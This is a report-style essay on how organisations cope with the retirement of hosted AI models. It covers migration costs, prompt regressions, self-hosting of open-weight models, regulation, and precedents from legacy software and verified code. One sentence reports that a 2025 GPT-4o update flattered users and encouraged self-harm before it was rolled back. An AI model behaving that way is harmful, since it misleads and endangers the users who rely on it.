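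Kim's data stop just before a much larger shutdown. OpenAI was due to retire GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and several smaller models on 23 October 2026, after about six months' notice. Four days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the old versions of GPT-4 and o1 were gone. Counting the organisations that moved in time would test six months' notice better than the preview models in Kim's sample do.

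Some migrations were late because the warning never reached the right person. Several developers in the sample learned of a retirement from the error message, and Kim notes that a provider's email is useless if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and left. Kim suggests putting the warning in the API's replies. OpenAI now does something close to this by including shutdown dates, where they exist, in the list of models a program can request from its API. The insurer could check that list every night and raise an alarm months ahead.

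### The cost in code

Most applications in Kim's sample needed only a tiny edit. In 94 per cent of cases, the developer had written the model's name directly into the source code, so moving to a new model meant finding the name and changing it. Applications that did more with the model needed more work, as these medians from Kim show.

| What the application does | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
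|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the replies | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents and adds passages to the prompt | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The insurer's assistant belongs in the third row. The last row is based on only 62 migrations, and the three heavier types differed less in the subset that the coders checked by hand. The general pattern still makes sense, since the developer has to recreate a fine-tuned model's behaviour some other way. Heavier applications had more to lose from a sudden shutdown, but most still migrated late.

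A common precaution is to send all requests through a software layer that can pass them to any provider, so that the model's name is set in one place. Only 3 per cent of the migrations happened in projects that already had such a layer. Seventy per cent of those migrations were also late, so projects with the layer still needed someone to track the retirement dates.

AI is making the editing easier. In Kim's sample, 43 per cent of the matched commits list an AI coding assistant as a co-author. OpenAI now advises customers to ask Codex, its coding agent, to migrate a project to the recommended replacement. Organisations still have to make sure that the new model does the old model's job.

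### Do the old prompts still work?

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries, had to change models twice in about a year. Tursio built its product in 2023 on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI deprecated in June 2024 with a year's notice. The company moved to a preview of GPT-4.5, but in April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire that model in three months. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1, which is now being phased out too.

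Tursio had a large set of regression tests, which are stored questions with known answers that developers rerun after every change. With the original prompts, GPT-4 passed all of them, GPT-4.1 passed 98 per cent and the GPT-4.5 preview 97.3 per cent. The failures would have been a nuisance in daily use. The newer models sometimes named database columns that did not exist, and GPT-4.1 could fail to sort results when a user asked about the "last three months". GPT-4 had filled in what the terse prompts left out, while GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and needed them spelled out.

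Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts, which grew from a few lines to as much as a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Because the engineers kept adjusting the prompts until the known failures disappeared, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would handle questions outside the tests. Tripathi and colleagues recognise this, and built a further set of 110 questions of varying difficulty from customers' real use. Their first migration took a couple of months. With the new test set and a fixed procedure, they estimate that a migration takes a couple of weeks.

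Experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4 per cent on average compared with the receiving model's usual prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) made a similar comparison using chess puzzles and found that the transferred prompt helped in 31 of 49 model pairings, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two.

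Plausibly, a prompt that mostly describes the task will carry over to a new model, while one that corrects a particular model's habits may be useless or harmful elsewhere. An organisation usually can't tell which kind it has until it tries. The number of prompts also matters. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a user's question may pass through a safety check, a step that works out what she wants, a rewrite of her query, the answer and a final formatting step. Each has its own prompt, which developers need to test again after a change of model. Tursio's software makes 33 calls to language models for an average question. The insurer, with one document search and one main prompt, would have little to retest.

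### A higher average can hide worse answers

Even if the insurer tests the replacement and its average score goes up, some answers may have become worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens across three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions from public tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and repeated each question 50 times because a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

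They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. To check the method, they shuffled the labels showing which model gave each answer. In at least 95 per cent of the shuffles, the method found no reliable changes.

Their results include the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, tested on 300 prompts that measure whether a model follows precise instructions. The average score rose by 1.9 points, from 62.8 to 64.6 per cent (the mismatch is due to rounding). The newer model was reliably better on 34 prompts, reliably worse on 25 and practically unchanged on 167. For the remaining 74, even 50 attempts per model were too few to tell. A customer who looked only at the average would have missed the 25 tasks that used to work more often.

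The same thing happened in all nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons. Where the average rose, performance still became reliably worse on between 4.4 and 8.3 per cent of the questions.

Running each test once, as a busy team might, would catch fewer than half of these losses. Of the 202 reliable declines across the nine comparisons, only 87 showed up as a right answer turning wrong when each model had a single attempt. Single attempts also showed a right answer turning wrong in 88 other cases, most of which reflected chance or changes too small or uncertain to count.

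Format can matter as much as content. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when Xu and Wu ignored differences in surface formatting. A person reading the reply might never notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact layout could fail.

These rates probably overstate the risk for routine work. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. In one widely used knowledge test that they rejected, only two of 30 sampled questions were uncertain enough to be useful. Asking whether a policy covers a burst pipe, with the relevant clause in the prompt, may be more like those easy questions. Xu and Wu also studied only one provider's models.

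Few of the developers in Kim's sample seem to have tested even the average. Only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mention an evaluation or regression tests, and 11 per cent of the changes add a line of code that checks or evaluates something. Some developers no doubt tested without recording it. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the results before switching. A customer who migrates after the shutdown can't do that unless it saved the old model's replies. In October 2026 somebody on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived replies from a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI also scheduled its testing tool, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on it had to move their tests as well as their models.

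### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), by Casey, Roberts and colleagues at Verint, shows what a careful migration involves. Verint sells software to call centres. One of its products does much the same job as the insurer's assistant, mainly for staff dealing with customers, and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. Verint has more than a dozen other products that use language models, and the company says it has faced a forced change like this about once a year.

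Verint began with eleven models from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. The product needs replies in a strict format that other software can read, and Verint dropped OpenAI's two open-weight models because they could not produce that format consistently. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B had the same trouble at first, but adding a few examples to the prompt fixed the problem.

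Finding out which models answered correctly was harder. Verint used 200 questions from each of two public test sets and 51 examples of its own. Marking every answer by hand would have taken too long, so the team had another language model do it, then hand-marked a sample of 146 answers to check its reliability. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic marker accepted about 90 per cent of the right answers, but also about 37 per cent of the wrong ones.

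Knowing these error rates, one can correct for them. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to begin with, the probability that an accepted answer is really right is

true acceptance rate ÷ (true acceptance rate + false acceptance rate) = 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 0.71.

The team repeated this calculation many times with different plausible error rates, which gave a range for the true difference between each candidate and Claude 3 Haiku. They dropped one of the public test sets because the models made too few mistakes on it to measure the marker's errors. One of the three human markers also made a mistake, accepting an answer that wrongly told a woman that a cap on state benefits did not apply to her because her husband was a pensioner.

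The team dropped three models at this stage because it could not be confident that they were better than the old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate but too slow. Of the five that remained, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best answers, but it cost more than the old model and was unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that Verint compared. Qwen3-32B was the cheapest and was available in all four, counting places where Verint could host the model itself. It answered Verint's own questions correctly about 10 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku (90 per cent interval 4 to 16) and took a little over half as long to reply. Verint made it the main replacement and chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve reading files.

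Verint's old prompt needed surprisingly little work. The team tried rewriting it for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, but no new version was clearly better on both test sets. Tursio's experience was different, perhaps because Verint's prompt already spelled out the rules and the format, while Tursio had relied on GPT-4 to infer what its prompt left unstated.

Verint's product works in several languages, but the team tested it only in English and relied on the replacements' multilingual training for the other languages. The test sets were also small, as the width of that interval suggests. Still, Verint knew far more about its new model than most of the developers in Kim's sample could have known about theirs.

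### Where users end up

Verint's choice was unusual. Of the migrations in Kim's sample that name a new model, only 8 per cent went to a different provider. About 70 per cent stayed with the same provider, typically moving to its designated replacement, and another 16 per cent kept that provider but added a second. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch providers than the others. Kim calls retirement a "forced upgrade funnel", which is an accurate description for small public projects.

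Larger organisations may be freer to switch to another company's model. Verint already had a way to compare models, and the results led it to move from a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps) to an open-weight one that it could run unchanged for years. Verint is only one example, but most of Datadog's customers already use several models, so trying a rival's would be a smaller change for them than for a software developer who has only used one.

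Some users cannot switch to a replacement because they need the same model. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 research papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third relied on at least one that its provider had shut down by June 2026. Nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service, and running them on a newer model would be a different experiment. Only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models identify the exact snapshot. The insurer would have a similar problem if a court asked it to reproduce advice that its assistant gave two years earlier. Such users have a good reason to prefer weights they can keep.

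For everyone else, forced retirement does seem to get people off an old model. The rush of migrations after Anthropic's shutdowns is hard to explain otherwise, and the popularity of GPT-4o in Datadog's records suggests that many customers would have kept their old model if they could. But many small developers appear to migrate with little thought, changing the model name in their code to the one the provider suggests and finding out later what else has changed. If the provider suggested a verified successor, most of them would probably adopt it in the same way.

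An organisation like Verint would be harder to persuade. A proof that a new model could not leak customers' data might help the model pass the initial privacy checks. The model would then have to produce output in the right format, answer at least as well as the old one, reply in about a second, and be available in every region at a price Verint would accept.

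## How long do self-hosted open-weight models run unchanged?

When Verint moved its call-centre software to Qwen3-32B, it chose a model that it could run for as long as it liked. In July 2026 Google pointed some of its cloud customers towards self-hosting too. Google sells access to other developers' open-weight models alongside its own, and on 21 July it deprecated 16 of them, including Llama 3.3, GLM 5, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model and several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. It retired them three months later.

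For each open-weight model, Google Cloud listed a "self-deploy alternative", which was generally the same model on machines the customer controls. A bank that relied on Llama 3.3, for example, could keep using it. Google also suggested moving to another hosted model, but gives no figures for how many customers did either.

A bank that takes Google's suggestion still rents its chips from a cloud company, but it no longer needs that company to keep offering the model. If Google stopped renting out those chips, the bank could copy the weights to another company's machines or to its own. This matters most for newer models that are hosted only briefly. GLM 5 came out in early 2026, and Google stopped hosting it before the end of October.

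The developer can't end such a deployment either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

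How long owners actually keep a self-hosted model is hard to find out.

### What internet scans have found

Some self-hosted models are accidentally visible from the internet. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone can then list the models on the server.

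*Silent Brothers*, by the security firm SentinelLABS, reports a search with Censys, a company that maps the internet, that found 175,108 servers running self-hosted open-weight models in 130 countries over 293 days in 2025. Most came and went, and 36 per cent were seen only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13 per cent, were seen more than 100 times each and accounted for 76 per cent of all observations. About 5,000 capable servers were reachable 87 per cent of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models, so their owners were probably using them.

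Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. SecurityWeek lists Qwen3 and Nomic-Bert next. Successors to Qwen2 and Gemma2 came out in spring 2025, early in the scan, but the older generations remained more common.

This is weaker evidence of frozen deployments than it looks. SentinelLABS calls the ranking exceptionally stable, but mainly because the top three came out in the same order whether it counted servers, observations or days online. That doesn't show whether any particular server kept its model. A server whose owner replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 would still count under Llama. The average number of models on a server also rose from three in March to four by the autumn, so many owners were adding models, and some of the older ones may have been sitting unused. Even servers that never changed were observed for less than ten months.

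The sample is also unusual. More than half of the servers were on telecom networks that include home internet connections, and a hospital or bank with competent security staff should not appear in the sample. This could bias the result in either direction. Hobbyists probably try new models more often than an insurer would, but people who leave a server open to the public internet may also forget to update it.

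Other scans add a little evidence. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 21,100 hosts on a single day. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a search from September 2025, and the number of servers found rose from 1,139 to more than 25,000 in April 2026, though some of the increase probably reflects a better search engine. In a sample of 254 servers in the EU, the most common model was the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which was then about 19 months old. The sample is a better clue than the SentinelLABS ranking because it identifies a version, but it covers only one moment.

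The data for a proper test may already exist. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), anyone can list the models on an exposed server, along with their exact sizes. If SentinelLABS and Censys kept those lists, they could compare the models on each of the 23,000 persistent servers at the beginning and end of the scan.

The age of the software on these servers also suggests that operators rarely change models. In February 2026 LeakIX found 12,269 exposed servers, of which about 1,000 ran versions of Ollama with a serious security flaw catalogued in 2024. Malware Patrol sampled 4,400 servers and found only about 7 per cent on the latest stable version. Old versions of Ollama often can't run newer model designs, and operators who haven't updated free software for a year or more are unlikely to compare new models every month. A few may have installed an old version recently,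 but neglect is the more likely explanation.

### Why download counts don't settle it

People still download old models in large numbers. BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018 for analysing text, had 40.1 million downloads in one month, according to Cloudsmith. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives cumulative counts up to 23 May 2026. Among models of seven to nine billion parameters, a version of Llama 3.1 from July 2024 led with 152 million downloads, and a version of Llama 2 from 2023 had 31 million. Cumulative counts favour old models, which have had longer to accumulate downloads, but recent downloads are also high. Fortune (2026) reports 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026 up to mid-August. Meta had released few open models in the previous year, so many of those downloads were probably of older ones.

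But much of this traffic comes from machines. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that raw counts show a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023. They attribute this to outdated automatic software that fetches models without really using them. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for serving language models, download OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts, instead attributes the popularity of old models to companies having built them into working systems. Both explanations are probably right for some downloads, but the totals don't show how many each accounts for.

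Download counts can also miss real use. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment may count as a single download if the organisation keeps its own copy. A careful institution with a frozen deployment would keep one. If the insurer copied Llama 3.1 to its server in August 2024 and has answered questions with it ever since, only that first download appears in the records. Download counts measure how many people are fetching a model now, which may have little to do with how many are still running copies they fetched years ago.

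Longpre and colleagues deal with the automated traffic by counting a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. This makes sense for measuring which new models are popular, and they argue that better versions are typically available well within a year. But it excludes the downloads that might show people choosing old models.

Even total download counts depend heavily on how researchers clean the data. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), using the dashboard built on Longpre and colleagues' data, report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand count 476 million for the whole Llama family by March 2026, after removing suspicious spikes from the earlier figures. Because these counts differ so much, they support few conclusions about how long deployments last.

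### Do users of open models move on?

Hugging Face (2026), citing Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The 2025 paper, *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, describes persistent communities as well as "nomadic" ones. Engagement measures public attention, so its decline is only weak evidence that people stop running a model. An insurer's IT department, for example, could keep using a model that works without commenting on it.

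Usage on OpenRouter, where customers rent models and can easily switch, is better evidence. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of the text that open models processed there fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. Zero here means that no Llama model was among the month's ten most used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter gave them figures. But in the same year, Llama was the most common model family on the exposed Ollama servers.

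People who rent Llama want different things from people who host it, so we can't safely infer that renters leave it and self-hosters keep it.

 OpenRouter's customers often want the largest models, while the owners of the Ollama servers mostly run small ones that fit on ordinary hardware.

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, offers a more careful measurement, for scientists. She followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, and used a language model to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. For each model she fitted a curve to the yearly number of papers using it. She defines the model's lifespan as the time during which that number stays at or above half its peak:

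lifespan = τ⁺ − τ⁻,

where τ⁻ is the model's age when use first reaches half the peak and τ⁺ its age when use falls below half again. Lifespans shrank by 23 per cent with each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last 0.77³, or about 46 per cent, as long.

After accounting for release year, Trišović found that scientists left open-weight models for newer ones about as fast as they left closed models, even though they could have kept using the open-weight models indefinitely. This counts against the idea that people freeze a model simply because they can.

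However, scientists choose a model for each new project, whereas the insurer's assistant keeps running the same model until somebody decides to change it. Trišović also acknowledges that a model embedded in a standard procedure may go uncited. The closest comparison for the insurer may be Datadog's customers, who had no deadline to leave GPT-4o and were still using it almost two years after its release.

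### Reasons to keep the same weights

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that there is little research on why people choose open models, so the motives for freezing one must be inferred mostly from what organisations stand to gain. The most obvious benefit is avoiding forced migrations. An institution that spends weeks testing each replacement could avoid repeating that work every year or so by hosting the model itself, though it would have to maintain the servers.

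Reproducibility is another motive, because providers retire hosted models. Dong and colleagues found 1,348 papers on language technology whose closed models from the three big developers had all been shut down. They also cite researchers who tried to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models and could not fully reproduce any of them. They want authors to state how others could repeat the work after a model is retired. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises social scientists to start with open models.

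But reproducing an old result only requires a copy of the weights and the software that ran them. A scientist can archive both and use a newer model for the next study. The insurer could store the old weights in case a court asks about past advice, while customers use the model that replaced them. Reproducibility is therefore a good reason to choose open weights, but a fairly weak reason to keep the same weights in service.

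### Do regulators favour fixed models?

Regulation could give organisations a stronger reason to keep a model unchanged, because those that have to prove their software works may have to repeat the proof after every change. The most explicit example is the draft Annex 22, which would add rules on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the standards that drug factories must meet. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the draft covers static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use, and excludes models that keep learning.

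Freezing an open-weight language model's weights isn't enough to satisfy the draft, which also requires a model in a critical task to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Language models normally choose their words partly at random. The draft says that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical manufacturing tasks at all. Scilife gives an example of the sort of system it would allow, which photographs each tablet and accepts or rejects it.

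That exclusion may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many respondents to the 2025 consultation supported allowing language models, and that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing the question. The agency planned a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of that year, according to Scilife, but no date has been set for the rules to take effect. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft on 19 October.

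If the final version allows language models but still requires fixed parameters, drug companies will have a good reason to keep weights they have tested. A dated snapshot of a hosted model might also meet the requirement, but only until the provider retires it.

A medical device manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

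These plans reduce the pressure to freeze a model, since a manufacturer can retrain it on new data without filing a new application. They would probably help less with replacing the model. A verified successor that worked quite differently would be hard to describe and test in advance, so the manufacturer might well need to file a new application.

### What wears a frozen deployment down

A model's weights don't wear out, but running them requires a working machine and a compatible program. If a server fails, its owner can copy the weights to a new one, but the new server's chips may need recent drivers, which may work only with a recent version of the serving program. That version may no longer run the model, because the program needs code for each model design and its maintainers may have dropped the code for an old design that few people use. The owner then has to find another program,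 pay somebody to adapt the code, or change models.

This is a smaller problem for small models. SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the model files it observed used 4-bit compression, which stores each parameter in about a quarter of the usual space. At 4 bits, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer can run it. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would still need more than 300 gigabytes. Hosting it takes several expensive chips, and the host will face a costly decision when those chips need replacing.

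Moving to new hardware can also make it hard to say whether a model is unchanged. Compressing the weights changes their values and may change some replies. Even with the same weights file, a different serving program can do the arithmetic in a different order and occasionally produce a different word. A drug company that had validated its system would probably want to freeze the serving program and drivers along with the weights.

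Freezing the whole system for validation makes security worse. The flaw that LeakIX found on about 1,000 servers let an attacker make Ollama download a model from a malicious source, write files anywhere on the machine and take complete control of it. The owner could fix this by updating Ollama without changing the model. But if the whole system is frozen, the owner must either test it again or leave the flaw unpatched. Keeping the server off the internet reduces the risk, and many institutions would do that anyway.

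Newer models are also better and cheaper to run. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that the cost of running open models has fallen between sixfold and fiftyfold in three years. An insurer that owns its server won't save that much by switching, because it has already paid for the chips. Switching saves more when the insurer has to buy a new server or handle many more customers, so an ageing machine may prompt it to reconsider the model as well.

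Even then, it might add the new model and keep the old one for its existing tasks. The growing number of models on the Ollama servers fits this pattern.

### How likely is "years unchanged"?

It is well established that an institution can run the same weights for years. Many people probably also still run open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. The scans, the outdated software and the continuing downloads are all evidence of this, though each is weak by itself.

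We can only guess how many institutions have kept one model in service for years. Most of the evidence concerns exposed servers, downloads or scientific papers, and none of it follows a bank's or a ministry's model over time. There has also been little time for long deployments. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so any assistant built on it is less than three and a half years old. BERT has been available for much longer, but how long an organisation keeps a small model that sorts text inside a search system is a poor guide to how long it will keep a general-purpose assistant.

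A survey could answer much of this question by asking institutions which weights they run, when they installed them and whether anything has changed since. Until someone does one, many frozen deployments will probably outlast the 16 months that Zhang and colleagues estimate for a typical hosted snapshot, since an institution could keep the same weights that long just by putting off a decision. Whether many will still be running the same weights after five or ten years is much less certain.

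## What does older software show about forced updates and frozen systems?

Nobody has yet run a large language model for ten years, but many organisations have kept conventional software for much longer. Their experience gives some idea of what happens when the owner alone decides when to replace a system. In a few other cases, a company replaced ordinary code with formally verified code for all its users at once, because it controlled how the code was distributed.

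### Software that outlives its machines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 large agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on attributes such as age, running costs and security risk. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) describes the 11 worst, which are about 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight of them use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that the agencies cannot fix without modernising.

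Old software doesn't necessarily run on old machines. The Treasury runs a 59-year-old tax system on hardware about a year old, and a 51-year-old one on hardware about six months old. It has presumably replaced its machines many times in half a century and moved the old software across each time. The insurer might likewise keep its frozen model when the server wears out.

GAO was looking for the worst cases, so these ages show how long a system can last but don't indicate a typical age. Its follow-up on an earlier list is better evidence of how fast owners replace a system after being told to. In 2019 GAO picked ten critical systems from 65 that agencies had named. By February 2025 the agencies had finished modernising three of the ten, and 28 of the 65. The Department of Health and Human Services expects to finish modernising its system, which supports clinical work and patient administration,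 in 2035, when the system will be about 65 years old.

Neglect explains only part of the delay. An agency whose earlier replacements went badly also has a reasonable argument for keeping its old system. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records. It abandoned the first three attempts over poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth began in 2017 and had reached five medical centres by 2022, but the department paused it in 2023 because veterans and clinicians complained that the new system was not meeting expectations. GAO found that users at those five sites were still generally dissatisfied in 2025.

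Savings don't give much short-term reason to replace old systems either. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers a federal fund that had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of them are expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but only 11 had saved anything so far, for a total of $13.5 million.

A system may keep running for years even after a decision to retire it. The US tax authority had marked 107 old systems for retirement by December 2023 but had no specific plan for switching off 105 of them, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, whose work GAO cites.

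### When support ends but the software keeps running

Vendors of conventional software often announce a date after which they will stop fixing faults. Unlike a retired hosted model, the program still works after that date. In 2016 GAO found that five of the 12 agencies it examined were using Microsoft operating systems from the 1980s and 1990s, more than a decade after Microsoft had stopped supporting them.

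In January 2023, about 1.1 million of the tax authority's software installations, or 23 per cent of those in use, counted as legacy software, and some were as many as 15 versions behind the current one. Updates existed, and the authority acknowledged that running legacy software added to its security risks and costs. The neglected Ollama servers that LeakIX found in 2026 fit the same pattern, though their owners may not have known about the problem.

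A frozen open-weight model is in a similar position to those Microsoft systems, but its owner faces even less pressure. Developers usually promise no support for the weights they release, so there is no end-of-support date.

Institutions commonly isolate systems that can no longer be updated, which removes the most urgent reason to replace them. One agency told GAO that part of its system could no longer receive updates, so it had cut the system off from the internet and from the department's own network. This is a sensible precaution, and an institution with a frozen model might well take it too.

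### Verified code that arrived with a browser update

In the opposite case, the provider can make a change without outside approval. Some of the best examples come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet connections private.

Firefox contains code from HACL*, a library of cryptographic functions. HACL*'s developers proved that the code computes what the published standards define, that it never touches memory it shouldn't, and that its running time doesn't reveal the secret keys it handles. HACL* is part of a larger collection called EverCrypt. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues call EverCrypt's use in Firefox and the Linux kernel perhaps the most noteworthy industrial adoption of verified software.

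Google did something similar with BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in its Chrome browser, which has billions of users. Some of BoringSSL's code for arithmetic on very large numbers comes from Fiat Cryptography, a program that generates such code along with a proof that it does the arithmetic correctly. Both browsers normally update themselves, so their users received the verified code without choosing it, and very few of them can have known about it.

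It helped that the old and new code had to produce identical outputs, because a cryptographic standard fixes one correct output for every input. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, and the proof covers the inputs they didn't test. As Chakarov and colleagues point out, a published standard also gives proof writers reliable documentation and clear properties to prove.

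### How Amazon replaced its authorization engine

Chakarov and most of the co-authors work at Amazon, which had no such standard when it decided to replace a central part of AWS, the authorization engine. The engine decides whether to allow a request to use a customer's data or machines. Customers write the rules, such as one that lets a user called Eve read and change the photographs in her own folder. The engine checks each request against the rules and returns one of three answers: allowed, explicitly denied because a rule forbids it, or denied because no rule allows it. More than 200 AWS services depend on the engine, and they call it over a billion times a second.

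By 2019 the engine was about ten years old, and its engineers found it increasingly hard to be confident that a change would not upset some customer. They spent four years writing a new engine that behaved like the old one and proving it correct.

They first worked out what the old engine did by reading its code and documentation, then wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. The specification could run as a program, so they tested it and the old engine on the same artificial requests and found 13 differences in an early version. They also proved 52 general properties of the specification, including that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule allowing it.

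They then wrote a fast version in Dafny and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. The implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. They built their own translator to turn the result into ordinary Java code, because the existing translator produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The people who operated the old engine, most of whom didn't know Dafny, wanted to review the code they would be running and would not have trusted it on the proof alone.

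Throughout 2023 AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one, sending it copies of real requests and comparing the two engines' answers without acting on the new one's. AWS began with 0.1 per cent of requests and gradually increased to all of them. The comparison revealed seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification. For example, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to keep the proofs simple, assuming that no customer's rule would depend on them, but in some circumstances the omission changed the answer.

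The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, but the two could still differ on others. If each request has an independent chance p of producing a mismatch, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper limit on p of about 3/n, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ here. At a billion requests a second, that would allow one mismatch roughly every four days. The proof cannot tighten this limit because it compares the new engine with the specification, not with the old engine.

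AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024. It kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month, found no differences and turned it off. Chakarov and colleagues report that the launch went without incident and that decisions became about three times as fast. Rungta, who led research of this kind at AWS, told a conference that it was "absolutely critical that users were not impacted by the change" (Rungta (2024), in *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*). Because the new engine gave the same answers, customers did not have to change their rules.

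This is Amazon's own account, and the team believes it was the first to replace such a heavily used old system in this way. Still, it is the closest thing to a precedent for substitution, because a verified component replaced an unverified one that was in constant use, without any action by customers.

Only a third of the project's effort went into the specification, the implementation and the proofs together. Another third went into the translator, and the last third into testing and validation. AI can help with those too, but automating the proofs alone would have left most of the work to do.

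### One change, two kinds of owner

We can't attribute the contrast between AWS and the US tax authority to who controls the updates, because the two differ in so many other ways. A recent change to internet encryption allows a better comparison, because the same improvement had to reach both browsers, which their makers update, and web servers, which their owners or hosting companies manage.

When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a secret key. The usual method is secure today, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it, and an attacker can record traffic now to decrypt it later. The replacement, called post-quantum key exchange, combines the old method with a new one that should withstand such a computer. It works only if both the browser and the website support it.

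Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between visitors and websites, can see both groups. A visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, which may then connect to the origin server, the machine where the website's owner keeps the content. In 2022, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves, so its use on the first connection has since depended only on browsers supporting it.

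The figures below come from Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) and *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). The September 2026 figures come from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026), which reports what Cloudflare published on 29 September.

| Date | Browser traffic using the new method | Origin servers supporting it |
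|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | under 3% | no figure |
| Start of 2025 | no figure | under 1% |
| Late October 2025 | just over 50% | no figure |
| February 2026 | over 60% | about 10% |
| September 2026 | about 70% | about 15% |

As GeekRadar explains, the first column counts requests and the second counts servers, so the figures don't show that browsers are nearly five times as far along. Suppose a network has a busy website and a quiet one, each on its own server, and only one server supports the new method. Half of the servers are ready, but the share of visits that benefit could be large or small, depending on which server it is.

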